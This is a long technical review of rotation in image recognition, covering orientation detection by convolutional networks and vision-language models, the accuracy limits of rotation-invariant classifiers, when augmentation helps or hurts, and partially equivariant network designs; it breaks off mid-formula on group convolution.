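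Convolutional detectors seem to use more specific parts of the layout. Swami and colleagues mapped the image regions that contributed most to their network's answers. In a confusing photograph of bamboo, the map highlighted the ground. In another, the network distinguished mountains from their reflections in water, which are nearly upside-down copies of the mountains' outlines.

Joshi and Guerzhoy made similar maps with guided backpropagation. This method works backwards through the network's layers from its answer to find the pixels whose values, if increased, would raise the answer's score. At each layer it discards negative contributions, so the map shows evidence that features are present but not evidence that others are absent. In an indoor photograph, the map highlighted the outline of a light fixture. In an upside-down photograph that the network classified as upright, the map highlighted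 a wine glass.

The mistake is more informative than the success because an upside-down wine glass resembles a hanging lamp, so a network that uses the shape of lamps should make this error. Joshi and Guerzhoy call their interpretations speculative, and a handful of chosen maps cannot show how often lamps affect a network's answer. They also don't show whether networks use the direction of the light, because the lamp's outline may be enough. Testing that would require pictures of the same scene lit from above and from below.

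Several findings suggest that the networks use the posture of animals and people. The features of Gidaris and colleagues' network responded strongly to heads and tails. The detectors' maps highlighted birds, people and, in one case, a partly hidden person. Swami and colleagues' detector did worse on collections with many animals, which its training photographs had lacked, as one would expect if it had to learn the usual posture of each kind of thing. Joshi and Guerzhoy got their best results when they started from weights trained to name ImageNet's objects. Their network also misjudged a photograph of a rooster even though the map highlighted the bird, so finding the animal is not enough if the network gets its posture wrong.

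All of this evidence is indirect. An experimenter could test the question more directly by rotating only the animal, leaving the background upright, and recording whether the detector's answer matches the orientation of the animal or the background.

There is less evidence that networks use text. A page of writing has a clear right way up, but neither of the two detector studies discusses a case in which writing determined the answer. The closest evidence is that some vision-language models can report the direction of a letter-shaped symbol on an eye chart.

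Processing traces are cues that have nothing to do with the scene. Woehrer's finding that some angle estimators relied on the JPEG grid is direct evidence that networks can use them. Gidaris and colleagues chose quarter-turns partly to avoid such traces. A program can make a quarter-turn by swapping rows with columns and then reversing the order of the rows:

```
original     rows and columns swapped     row order reversed
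  1 2                  1 3                       2 4
  3 4                  2 4                       1 3
```

The result is the original turned 90 degrees anticlockwise, with no blur and, if the picture is square, no empty corners. The JPEG grid also lines up with the original grid if the side of the square is a multiple of eight pixels. In the test with eight angles, the 45-degree turns needed interpolation, and the researchers cropped every turned picture to a central square without empty areas.

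A quarter-turn leaves one trace if the photograph isn't square. Joshi and Guerzhoy shrank each photograph to fit inside a square and filled the rest with black, so a wide photograph has black bars above and below it, which move to the sides when it is turned. In a collection of mostly wide photographs, bars at the sides are a sign that the picture is sideways. The bars don't distinguish upright from upside down, or one sideways position from the other, so a detector that used only the bars would be right at most half the time. They could have contributed to the 98.5%, but most of the information must have come from the scene.

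### Vision-language models on the same task

General-purpose models have had no such training. Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *RotBench*, collected 350 pictures, turned them anticlockwise by the four angles and asked vision-language models to choose the angle from four options. Their smaller set of 50 pictures gave these results when the models answered directly:

| | Upright | 90° | 180° | 270° | 90° and 270° added |
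|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 196 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% | 100 |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% | 86 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% | 72 |

The human scores are high partly because the researchers discarded pictures that at least two of three people got wrong. The models' scores at the two sideways angles are still far too low for pictures that people find clear.

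The last column helps to explain them. Suppose a model always detects that a picture is sideways but cannot distinguish 90 degrees from 270, and answers "90" with probability b in either case. Its accuracy is then b on pictures at 90 degrees and 1 − b on those at 270, so the two always add up to 100%. GPT-5 fits this description almost exactly, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro come close. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, does worse and also misses nearly every upside-down picture.

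Niu and colleagues then gave two models only sideways pictures and asked whether each had been turned clockwise or anticlockwise. GPT-4o answered "anticlockwise" for 248 of the 300 pictures turned anticlockwise and 259 of the 300 turned clockwise, so its answers contained almost no information about the direction. GPT-5 showed less bias on a smaller version of this test but did no better than the other models on the four-way task.

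Features that ignore mirroring would produce this pattern. If M mirrors a picture from left to right and r is a quarter-turn, then

M r x = r⁻¹ M x.

Mirroring a photograph turned by 90 degrees gives the mirrored photograph turned by 270. Mirrored photographs usually look as natural as the originals, so a network that treats mirror images alike cannot distinguish the two sideways positions. It can still recognise an upside-down picture, because the mirror image of an upside-down photograph is also upside down. The pictures that Teterwak and colleagues rebuilt from label scores had similarly lost the distinction between left and right. RotBench did not test this explanation, which would not account for every error in the table.

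Giving the models written descriptions, depth maps or outlines of the objects did not consistently improve their answers, nor did asking them to reason step by step. Niu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on 1,000 photographs from another collection. Its accuracy on upside-down pictures rose to about 80%, but its accuracy at 90 and 270 degrees fluctuated during training, with each gain at one angle matched by a loss at the other.

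In 2017, an AlexNet told all four angles apart with 95% accuracy. It was trained on 45 times as many photographs and tested on different pictures, so the figures are not directly comparable. But given its accuracy, it is likely that neural networks can do the task and that ordinary photographs contain the necessary cues.

A voting method recovers some of the missing accuracy. Call the model's answer a(x). For a correct answer, turning the picture by a further angle should add that angle:

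a(gx) = a(x) + angle of g, counting 360° as 0°.

The program makes four copies of the picture, turned by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. It has the model estimate the angle of each copy, subtracts the turn it added, and takes the most common result. Suppose the picture is at 270 degrees and the model mistakes this for 90, but is right about the other three copies. Those copies are at 0, 90 and 180 degrees, so subtracting the added turns gives 270 for all three, which outvotes the error. With voting, GPT-4o scored between 80% and 88% at every angle, compared with 21% at 270 degrees without it. The method needs four answers per picture and works only if the program knows which angles are possible.

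### Newer models and eye charts

The RotBench figures are for models from 2025 that newer ones have since replaced, and the 2026 studies use other tasks. *Seeing Isn't Orienting* tested 24 models on questions about how objects are oriented. The commercial models did better than the open ones but still did poorly overall.

In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) tested four commercial chat services with tumbling-E charts, which are used to test the eyesight of people who cannot read Roman letters. Each symbol is a capital E with its arms pointing right, left, up or down. Operators uploaded the charts and asked which way each E pointed. Each service has a fast mode and a slower mode that reasons before it answers.

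| Service | Fast mode | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 97.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude | 76.3% | 78.9% |
| Grok | 64.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemini | 43.0% | 64.4% |

These results show that at least some current models can read orientation, although a single average can hide large differences in performance. All four services did well when every E pointed right, as in normal writing, and "right" was the most common wrong answer from Grok and Gemini in fast mode. This pattern resembles reliance on an orientation prior when the evidence is weak.

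Claude's errors were different. In fast mode, it read every symbol correctly on a chart of downward Es but none on a chart of upward Es, mostly answering "down". An E with its arms up is a normal E turned 90 degrees anticlockwise, and an E with its arms down is one turned 270 degrees. The RotBench models confused the same two angles. GPT read the upward chart with about 97% accuracy, so not all such models confuse these angles.

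Accuracy also depended on how the picture reached the model. With instructions that explained how to read the symbols, Claude scored 98.6% on the same charts through its programming interface, but 72% to 74% in the chat service. Wasif and colleagues could not separate the possible causes, which include differences in image processing and in hidden instructions, and they did not record the exact model version in every session. The six charts, all of one symbol, also differ greatly from photographs, where a model has to find the cues before it can use them.

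### Angles that the encoder keeps and the answer loses

When a vision-language model gets a picture's angle wrong, the encoder, which turns the picture into features, may have lost the information about the angle, or the language part may have failed to use it. Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) tested the encoders of four open models on their own in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*.

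For two of the models, the researchers turned each of six photographs in one-degree steps and cropped away the empty corners, which gave 180 versions of each. They trained a linear formula on the encoder's features for 80% of the versions and tested it on the rest. The formula predicted the sine and cosine of the angle instead of the angle itself, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same direction but far apart as numbers. The average error was below 3 degrees for every photograph.

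The models' own answers were much worse. Each model received the original picture and a rotated version and had to give the difference in rotation. For the 180 rotated versions of a dog photograph, LLaVA-OneVision answered "90" 149 times and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 142 times.

The fault therefore seems to lie less in the encoder than in how the rest of the model uses its features. However, each formula was trained and tested on rotated versions of one photograph, so most test angles were within a degree or so of a training angle. The formula could predict them without any information about which way up dogs stand. A similar formula might succeed on the raw pixels, and testing this would be a useful control. The 180 versions also cover only half a circle, so the test leaves out the confusion between 90 and 270 degrees.

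A second experiment covered the full circle. To test two older models that use CLIP encoders, the researchers placed a round patch showing a dog, a lizard or a train on an upright background and turned only the patch. The error was again below 3 degrees. When they turned the background as well, a formula trained on upright backgrounds was off by 80 degrees or more on average, close to the 90 degrees expected from random guesses. Training with turned backgrounds brought the error below 4 degrees, even when the test used a different pattern of lines behind the patch. The features evidently contain the patch's angle, but mixed with the angle of everything else in the picture.

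Information about the angle is also spread across many features. Gopinath and colleagues replaced features of one version of a picture with those of a version turned by 9 degrees, until the formula gave 9 degrees. In LLaVA-OneVision, they had to replace at least 540,000 of about 3.4 million values. They suggest that the language part may find it hard to learn to use information spread this widely, but they have not tested this.

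Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, found a similar gap with objects that turn between two views, which is a different task from turning a flat picture. The best of 12 models were almost always right about whether an object had turned, but even rough estimates of how far it had turned were near chance. When the models had to give an exact angle, at least 92% of their answers were 0, 90 or 180 degrees. A simple linear formula applied to the models' internal features did better than their answers. The researchers propose a small decoder that reads out a rough angle and passes it back to the model as text.

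### Recognising a turned thing and knowing its angle

When a picture is rotated, its label should stay the same, but the angle a network reports should change by exactly the angle of the turn. Some pictures can be labelled correctly at every rotation even though they have no correct angle to report. A plain ball, for example, looks the same after a quarter-turn, so its reported angle would have to stay the same and also increase by 90 degrees.

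A model can also recognise both views of a picture without being able to predict one from the other. For *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 342 pictures of short strings, using six characters that remain legible upside down. Turning a string by 180 degrees reverses its order and replaces each character with its upside-down counterpart, so 68 becomes 89. Nine open models had to read each string as shown, read the turned picture, and predict the turned reading from the original picture alone.

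Six of the nine models read both the original and the turned strings with more than 90% accuracy, but the best prediction score was 6.1%. Telling the models not to copy the string, or giving them a general rule for the turn, made no consistent difference. Predictions were still much worse than reading when the researchers supplied the strings as text with no picture, so poor vision cannot be the whole explanation. Part of the difficulty may be that prediction requires reordering and replacing characters, which reading a turned picture does not.

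While one of the models, Qwen3.5-VL-9B, was predicting, its internal features resembled those it had when reading the turned picture. In the last layers, however, the scores shifted back towards the original string. This is a case study of one model, but it fits the encoder experiments, in which usable information about rotation was present but did not reach the answer.

A network can still use the same features to identify an object and to tell which way up the picture is. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021), in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, trained networks with two outputs that shared a set of layers. One output identified the object and the other predicted which of the four angles the picture had been rotated to. They then tested each network on hundreds of copies of its test set, altered by changes such as blur, noise and shifted colours. When a network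 was poor at predicting the angle on a copy, it was usually poor at identifying objects there too. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.98 for CIFAR-10 and 0.88 for a set of everyday photographs, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

Blur can hide both a dog's breed and its posture, so the correlation does not show that either readout depends on the other. The correlation was strong enough for Deng and colleagues to estimate a classifier's accuracy on new pictures without labels. On a set of CIFAR-style photographs, they predicted 91.9% accuracy, and the true figure was 88.2%. They chose rotation as the second task partly because it did not make the networks worse at naming objects, whereas a jigsaw task did. The object readout trained only on pictures in their original position, so the experiment does not show how well it would have named objects in the rotated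 copies whose angles the other readout could report.

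## Sixes, nines and labels that depend on angle

A classifier that changes its label for a photograph of a dog when the picture is rotated has made a mistake, but changing the label of an upside-down 6 to 9 may be correct. In other pictures, the correct label is the same at every angle, but the angle still helps to identify the subject because some angles are more common than others. Full rotation invariance can lower accuracy both when the correct label depends on the angle and when the angle only helps to identify the subject.

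### The best accuracy an invariant classifier can reach

A rotation-invariant classifier gives every picture in an orbit the same label. Its best choice is the label that occurs most often in that orbit, so

best accuracy = Σ_O max_y P(O, y),

where P(O, y) is the probability that a test picture belongs to orbit O and has the correct label y.

Suppose a collection contains the ten digits in equal numbers, and every 6 is exactly a 9 turned by 180 degrees. The other eight digits have their own orbits, so the classifier can label all of them correctly, which is 80% of the collection. Sixes and nines share their orbits, so it can be right about only half of them, which adds 10%. Its maximum accuracy is therefore 90%, however large the network or its training set. If sixes made up 15% of the pictures and nines 5%, the classifier would do best to answer "6" for both, and its maximum accuracy would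 be 95%.

In a plain typeface, a half-turn also changes p into d, b into q and n into u. If all 26 letters are equally common, these three pairs limit an invariant classifier's accuracy to 23/26, or 88%. Quarter-turns change arrows pointing up, right, down and left into one another, so if all four are equally common, a classifier invariant to quarter-turns is limited to 25%. A classifier invariant only to half-turns can reach 50%, because it can still distinguish vertical arrows from horizontal ones. The same limits apply to tumbling-E eye charts.

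### Printed and handwritten digits

In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023), Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested the 90% ceiling with a network invariant to quarter-turns and mirror images. They compared it with an ordinary convolutional network on printed digits in many fonts and on handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection.

| Digits and network | All digits | Sixes | Nines |
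|---|---|---|---|
| Printed, ordinary | 96.6% | 94.9% | 96.1% |
| Printed, invariant | 92.5% | 63.1% | 76.2% |
| Handwritten, ordinary | 98.2% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| Handwritten, invariant | 96.2% | 93.7% | 95.3% |

The invariant network beat the supposed 90% ceiling by 2.5 points on printed digits. The formula is still correct, but the 90% figure assumes that a rotated 9 looks exactly like a 6, and in some fonts the two differ slightly. If the network could not tell the two apart at all, its accuracies on sixes and nines would add up to at most 100%. They add up to 139% for printed digits and 189% for handwritten ones, where the shapes differ more.

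Rotation invariance accounts for only part of the 2-point loss in accuracy on handwritten digits, because this network was also invariant to mirroring. Its accuracy fell most on twos, from 98.6% to 91.8%. A 2 flipped top to bottom resembles a 5, and a 4 resembles a 7 after a quarter-turn and a flip.

Weiler and Cesa (2019), in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, varied rotation and mirror symmetry separately. They trained networks on 12,000 upright handwritten digits and tested them on 50,000. The error rate was 0.82% with neither symmetry, 0.95% with invariance to 16 evenly spaced rotations, and 1.68% with invariance to those rotations and to mirroring. Every network in this family that combined mirroring with quarter-turns had an error rate of at least 1.64%, while those that combined mirroring with half-turns, or with turns of 60 or 120 degrees, had error rates of at most 1.05%.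 This suggests that the extra errors come from fours and sevens, which are confused only when mirroring is combined with a quarter-turn.

Rotation invariance alone therefore lowered accuracy on upright digits by 0.13 points, far less than 10. Rotated MNIST, a second collection, gives another estimate. Its digits are at random angles, so a network can separate sixes from nines only by their shape. Weiler and Cesa's best network had an error of 0.68%. Its output was the same whichever of 16 angles a digit had, so the true accuracy ceiling for handwritten digits must be at least about 99.3%.

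Many experiments avoid the problem by leaving out a digit. *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (2026) drops the nines, as Moskalev and colleagues did. This is reasonable in a study of how networks learn symmetry, but such tests cannot measure how much accuracy a classifier loses by being invariant to rotation.

### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic symmetry

When the task is to name an arrow's direction, every rotation changes the label, but few tasks are this uniform. Wang and colleagues therefore classify each pair of a picture x and a rotation g separately.

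| Type of symmetry | Does gx occur in the data? | Label of gx | Example under a half-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Same as for x | 0 |
| Incorrect | Yes | Different | 6 |
| Extrinsic | No | Irrelevant | 4 |

An upside-down 4 is extrinsic because it looks like no digit that people normally write.

Their main theorem says that the smallest possible error of an invariant classifier is the sum of the total dissent over all orbits, which equals 1 minus the ceiling above. An orbit's total dissent is the combined probability of its pictures whose label differs from the most common label in that orbit. For example, suppose one orbit consists of two pictures with different labels and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, and every other orbit has a single label. The best invariant classifier gives both pictures the label of the more common one, so its error is 0.3.

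The bound assumes that each picture is as common in testing as in training. Some invariant function always reaches it, but a real network may do worse. Calculating the bound requires knowing how often each picture occurs, which Wang and colleagues describe as the theory's main limitation. A good guess is possible for digits or arrows, but usually not for photographs.

One experiment tested the bound on a task that mixed correct and incorrect symmetry, using mirroring instead of rotation. A simulated robot had to stack two blocks in a share c of the trials, and in the rest it had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. Mirror symmetry does no harm in stacking, but a network with this symmetry cannot tell left from right when sorting, so it can succeed in at most half of the sorting trials. Its highest possible success rate overall is therefore c + (1 − c)/2, and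 the measured rate was close to this limit across values of c.

Extrinsic pairs add nothing to the bound, because the rotated picture never occurs in the data and so cannot cause errors. Most rotated photographs are close to this case. An upside-down fire engine, for example, is very rare, and when one does occur, its label is still "fire engine". The theory therefore puts almost no limit on how accurate a rotation-invariant classifier can be on ImageNet. This is consistent with the results for EQ-VMamba, whose symmetry under quarter-turns did not lower its accuracy on upright photographs.

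But extrinsic symmetry can still make a task harder to learn. Wang and colleagues give an example with four points, which these coordinates illustrate:

| Point | First value | Second value | Third value | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | A |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | B |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | −1 | B |

A linear classifier multiplies each value by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. It can separate A from B with the third value alone. If it must ignore the sign of the third value, it can use only the first two values. No straight line then separates the labels, so it gets at most three points right. This symmetry is extrinsic, because flipping the sign doesn't turn any of the four points into another. A more flexible classifier could still solve the task, but it would have to learn a more complicated rule.

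The same thing happened in a second robot task. The left and right sides of the workspace had different shades of grey, so a mirrored scene never occurred in the data. The mirror-symmetric network could have learned which shades belonged to which side, but it succeeded in only 71.5% of trials, compared with 99.5% for an ordinary network. Earlier work had found tasks where extrinsic symmetry helps, and Wang and colleagues do not settle how to predict whether it will help or hurt.

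### When the label stays the same but the angle is evidence

Ignoring the angle can make a classifier less accurate, as the invented rates for the rabbit-duck outline illustrate. In a set with equal numbers of duck and rabbit pictures, the outline appeared in 8 duck pictures and 2 rabbit pictures at one angle, and in 1 duck picture and 9 rabbit pictures at the other. A classifier that uses the angle labels 17 of these 20 pictures correctly, or 85%. An invariant classifier does best by labelling all 20 "rabbit", which is correct for 11, or 55%.

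Rotation augmentation gives arrows wrong labels, because a left arrow keeps the label "left" after it is turned. The labels of turned ducks stay correct, and augmentation only stops the classifier from using the angle as evidence. If the classifier will have to work on pictures at random angles, the angle is not useful evidence anyway, so the classifier loses nothing by ignoring it.

Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, study datasets in which rotation doesn't change the true labels but some angles are more common than others. They call this distributional symmetry breaking. Their examples include baseballs, which appear at any angle in photographs, and coffee mugs, which usually don't. In some datasets the preferred angle comes from the subject, and in others from a convention, such as the way software aligns a crystal.

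They also place sixes and nines in this group, whereas Wang and colleagues use the 6 as their example of incorrect symmetry. Which category fits depends on whether a 6 turned upside down is the same picture as a 9. In some fonts it is, so the label changes with the angle. In handwriting the shapes usually differ a little, so a turned 6 is still recognisably a 6, and the angle is only strong evidence of which digit was written.

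An invariant network cannot pick up this evidence during training either. Lawrence and colleagues prove that turning each training picture by a different angle would not change the network's weights at any step of gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step. Nobody could therefore tell from the network's weights or outputs whether the training pictures had been upright.

### A test for preferred angles

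To measure how much more often a collection's pictures appear at some angles than at others, Lawrence and colleagues split the collection at random into two halves and turn each picture in one half by a random angle. They then train a small network to tell original pictures from turned ones, and use its accuracy on held-out pictures as the measure. An accuracy of 50% means that the network found no angle more common than the others. The test needs no labels and resembles the rotation prediction of Gidaris and colleagues, but with two possible answers instead of four.

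With a finite set of turns, even a perfect network cannot reach 100%, because some of the random turns are by 0 degrees. Suppose an orbit has r versions and version i occurs with probability θᵢ in the original collection. After random turning, each version has probability 1/r. The best network answers "original" for every version with θᵢ above 1/r and "turned" for the rest, which gives

accuracy = 1 − ½ Σᵢ min(1/r, θᵢ).

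Here are some examples for quarter-turns, where r = 4:

| Share of pictures at 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 50% |
| 50%, 0%, 50%, 0% | 75% |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 72.5% |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 87.5% |

In the last row, the network labels every upright picture "original". It mislabels only the quarter of turned pictures that were turned by 0 degrees, which make up one eighth of the test.

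On MNIST, the measured accuracy was 86.9%, close to the maximum of 87.5%, so handwritten digits have a very strong preferred angle. Rotating some of the digits beforehand lowered the accuracy as the formula predicts.

A low score doesn't guarantee that the angle is unimportant. In a collection with equal numbers of sixes and nines, each exactly a half-turn of the other, the angle alone determines the label. But turning a 6 produces an ordinary-looking 9, so the test's best possible accuracy with half-turns is 50%. Lawrence and colleagues found a similar problem with artificial points on two interleaved spirals at different heights. A point moved to the other height is unusual only if one knows which spiral it belongs to, which is the hard part of the task. The test stayed near 50%, even though augmentation with vertical shifts lowered accuracy on the task.

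### Does the angle predict the label?

Images can have a strong preferred angle even if knowing the angle doesn't help to label them. If every digit were upright and no two different digits looked alike at any angle, knowing the angle wouldn't help to tell them apart. Lawrence and colleagues therefore use a second measure.

A small network with random weights first assigns an angle to each picture. By design, turning the picture by 90 degrees changes the assigned angle by 90 degrees, but an angle of zero need not mean upright. A second small network then predicts the label from the assigned angle alone. The researchers repeat this after turning every picture at random, which removes any link between angle and label. The measure is the ratio of the two results, arranged so that a value above 1 means the angle predicts the label.

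The researchers compared this measure with the effect of rotation augmentation on several datasets. One of them, ModelNet40, contains three-dimensional computer models of everyday objects, which they rotated. Guesses of the category from orientation alone were correct 12.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% after random rotation, a ratio of 1.41. Augmentation lowered accuracy on the original test objects from 78.1% to 62.0%.

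The original-or-turned test reached 98.3% on QM9, a collection of small molecules, probably because the software that generated the molecules lines them up in a standard way. But the second measure was only 1.02 to 1.05 for the chemical properties tested, and augmentation helped or did no significant harm for nearly all properties. A preferred orientation is therefore not enough reason to avoid augmentation.

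On MNIST the second measure worked poorly. With quarter-turns there are only four possible angles, so a network that knows nothing else can name at most four of the ten digits and cannot exceed about 40%. The angle may also say little about digits other than 6 and 9. The effect of augmentation was correspondingly small:

| Training on MNIST | Upright test digits | Randomly quarter-turned test digits |
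|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 98.8% | 40.7% |
| Random quarter-turns | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Outputs averaged over all four turns | 98.0% | 98.0% |

Augmentation lowers accuracy by 1.2 points on upright digits and raises it by 57 points on rotated ones, so it would be worthwhile even if only a small share of the digits in use were rotated.

### How augmentation can hurt when the labels are invariant

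In the rabbit-duck example, the angle helps because the outline is ambiguous. Lawrence and colleagues show that augmentation can also hurt when the invariant features fully determine the correct answer, apart from random noise. They prove this for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of the features.

Some features stay the same when the input is rotated, and others change. The correct label depends only on the features that stay the same. In this setting, training on all rotated copies is equivalent to deleting every feature that changes. Whether that helps depends on how the number of features d compares with the number of training examples n.

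If d is smaller than n − 1, and training simply finds the best fit, augmentation always helps. The expected error is

σ² d / (n − d − 1) without augmentation and σ² d₀ / (n − d₀ − 1) with it,

where σ² is the amount of noise in the training answers and d₀ is the number of invariant features. With 100 examples, 50 features and 10 invariant ones, the error falls from 1.02σ² to 0.11σ². Deleting 40 useless features leaves fewer weights that can fit the noise. This holds even if the data have a strong preferred angle.

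The harm occurs in the over-parameterised regime, where there are more features than examples. Modern networks often work in a similar regime, with more weights than training pictures. A changing feature that nearly always rises and falls with an invariant one carries useful information about the answer. In a collection of upright pictures, for instance, "dark region at the top" might accompany an invariant feature that matters. Augmentation breaks this link, so the model can no longer use the changing feature.

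The proof covers a simplified case with a limited number of strongly linked pairs of features and many weak directions, which are combinations of features that hardly vary. A model with more features than examples fits the training noise exactly. It can spread that noise thinly across the many weak directions, so the noise has little effect on new examples. Deleting the changing features removes many of these directions and concentrates the noise in those that remain.

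The researchers ran a simulation with 100 examples, 500 features (200 of them invariant) and 50 linked pairs. In the limit of very strong links, the formulas in their proof give an error of 1.25σ² without augmentation and 2σ² with it. Augmentation was also worse in the simulation when the links were strong.

In the limit of strong links, augmentation is guaranteed to do worse when there are more invariant features than examples but fewer linked pairs than examples. Outside these conditions, the result varies. Even when all angles are equally common, augmentation can hurt if the number of invariant features is close to the number of examples, because the fit becomes very unstable. The theorem is about linear models and does not estimate the loss for an image classifier, but it refutes the common assumption that augmentation must help whenever the labels are invariant.

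### Rotation symmetry in the early layers only

Even upright photographs contain edges and curves at many angles, so small parts of a picture usually have a weaker preferred angle than the whole. Lawrence and colleagues measured this difference in their three-dimensional collections. The original-or-turned test was 96.6% accurate on complete ModelNet40 objects of 1,024 points, 81.5% on neighbourhoods of 100 points and 55.6% on neighbourhoods of 10 points.

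This suggests using rotation symmetry for small features and dropping it for large ones, which Weiler and Cesa call group restriction. Their early layers use 16 rotated copies of each filter and keep the resulting feature maps separate. From a chosen depth on, the network treats the 16 maps as unrelated, so later layers can use the map for horizontal edges differently from the map for vertical ones.

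On upright handwritten digits, this did better than either extreme:

| Layers with 16 rotated copies | Error on upright digits |
|---|---|
| None | 0.82% |
| First only | 0.80% |
| First three | 0.76% |
| First five | 0.75% |
| All, with an invariant readout | 0.95% |

Adding mirror symmetry to the first five layers lowered the error further, to 0.68%, but keeping both symmetries through the last layer raised it to 1.68%. Mirror symmetry is evidently useful for processing strokes, even though the network must still tell mirrored digits apart.

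On rotated MNIST, the ranking was reversed, and the network with 16 rotations in all layers had a lower error (0.82%) than the network without rotation symmetry (2.48%), although the latter had trained on rotated digits. Most of the gain came from the first few angles. The error was 1.32% with two rotations, 1.02% with four and 0.84% with eight, and it levelled off at around 8 to 12 rotations.

Weiler and Cesa reached an error of 0.68% on rotated MNIST with a larger network that kept its rotation symmetry throughout and dropped only mirror symmetry near the end. Cohen and Welling's 2016 network, which used four rotations, had an error of 2.28%.

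Early symmetry also helped with photographs. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had an error of 3.87%, while a version with eight rotations in its first block of layers, four in the second and none in the third had 3.20%. The best version also used mirroring and kept four rotations in the last block, and its error was 2.91%. A matching version without those rotations in the last block had 3.13%. That difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, so keeping quarter-turn symmetry to the end did no measurable harm for these photographs.

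How the readout handles the angle can matter more than symmetry in earlier layers. In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, two networks with the same number of weights, one whose readout keeps the angle and one whose readout discards it, differ by 5 points on average. *On Making SE(2)-Invariant Networks Optimal* (2026) reports that fully invariant networks match or beat equivariant ones two to three times their size, but mainly on rotated benchmarks and satellite pictures, where the angle is little help in choosing a label.

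### Networks that learn how much symmetry to keep

Choosing the right depth by hand means training many versions of a network. Romero and Lohit (2021), in *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data*, let each layer learn its own range of angles. Each layer computes features only for angles between −θ and θ, rather than all round the circle, and training adjusts θ along with the other weights. The layer has no rotation symmetry if θ shrinks to 0 and full symmetry if it grows to 180 degrees.

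The first test of the partially symmetric network used handwritten sixes turned to every angle. The correct label was "6" if the digit was within 90 degrees of upright and "9" otherwise. A fully symmetric network scored 50%, the most such a network can score on this task, and the partially symmetric one scored 100%.

On standard collections, accuracy with up to 16 sampled angles per layer was as follows:

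| Network | Rotated MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rotation symmetry | 97.2% | 83.1% | 48.0% |
| Full symmetry | 99.2% | 86.6% | 51.6% |
| Learned range in each layer | 99.2% | 89.1% | 57.3% |

In these small networks, even full symmetry was better than none. In a deeper network with four sampled angles, full symmetry lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.2% to 89.7%, while learned ranges raised it to 92.3%. Weiler and Cesa had found no such harm. The difference may arise because their last block used only exact quarter-turns, while Romero and Lohit's networks sampled angles from the whole circle. Neither study tested this explanation.

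The layer at which the symmetry ends also affects accuracy. When Romero and Lohit removed it only in the final convolutional layer, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 52.5%, nearly 5 points below the network that learned a range for every layer. The learned ranges often narrowed halfway through the network and widened again afterwards. The later layers could not restore full symmetry, but they could use the extra angles to store features that depended on the picture's orientation.

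Other methods set the amount of symmetry differently. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* lets the designer choose any amount from full symmetry to none. *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (2026) adds an unconstrained component to each layer and learns how much to use it. The component's weight settles at no more than the distance between the training data and a symmetrised version of them, which is close to what the original-or-turned test measures. If all angles are equally common and the labels don't depend on them, that distance is zero and the layer becomes fully symmetric.

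A single range per layer is still too crude if some pictures keep their label when turned and others don't. *Variational Partial Group Convolutions for Input-Aware Partial Equivariance of Rotations and Color-Shifts* (2024) presents a method that adjusts the range for each picture. One of its test datasets contains sixes and sevens with their upside-down copies. A turned 6 counts as a 9 but a turned 7 is still a 7, so the network has to distinguish half-turns only for the 6. On CIFAR-10, where pictures differ less in how much symmetry they need, this method performed about as well as learning one range per layer.

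Augmentation can also be selective without changing the network's design. Lawrence and colleagues reused their network that tells original pictures from turned ones to decide which turned copies to train on. They kept a copy only if that network gave it at least a 45% probability of being an original. An upside-down 4 would normally fail this check, while an upside-down 0 could pass. They tested the method on 1,000 training digits from three versions of MNIST, in which all the digits, none of them, or only the threes, fours and fives were randomly turned. In each case, accuracy was close to that of full augmentation or no augmentation, whichever was better. However, the check doesn't use labels, so an upside-down 6 that looks like a normal 9 could pass and enter training with the label "6".

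## A network built to keep track of quarter-turns

An ordinary network may learn rotated copies of its filters, but group convolution, which Cohen and Welling introduced in 2016, guarantees them by applying every filter at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. It keeps the four feature maps separate, so a quarter-turn of the picture only turns the maps and changes their order. Networks built this way are often more accurate on upright photographs too, especially when training pictures are scarce.

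### Four angles in every layer

Let f be the picture, ψ a filter, x a position and r one of the four turns. The first layer computes

F(r, x) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(r⁻¹(y − x)),

which is the ordinary sliding sum with the filter turned by r.

The maps that enter the second layer have an angle as well as a position, so the filters there need both. Each filter φ has four grids of weights, one for each angle s of the incoming maps:

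G(r, x) = Σ_s Σ_y F(s, y) φ(r⁻¹s, r⁻¹(y − x)).

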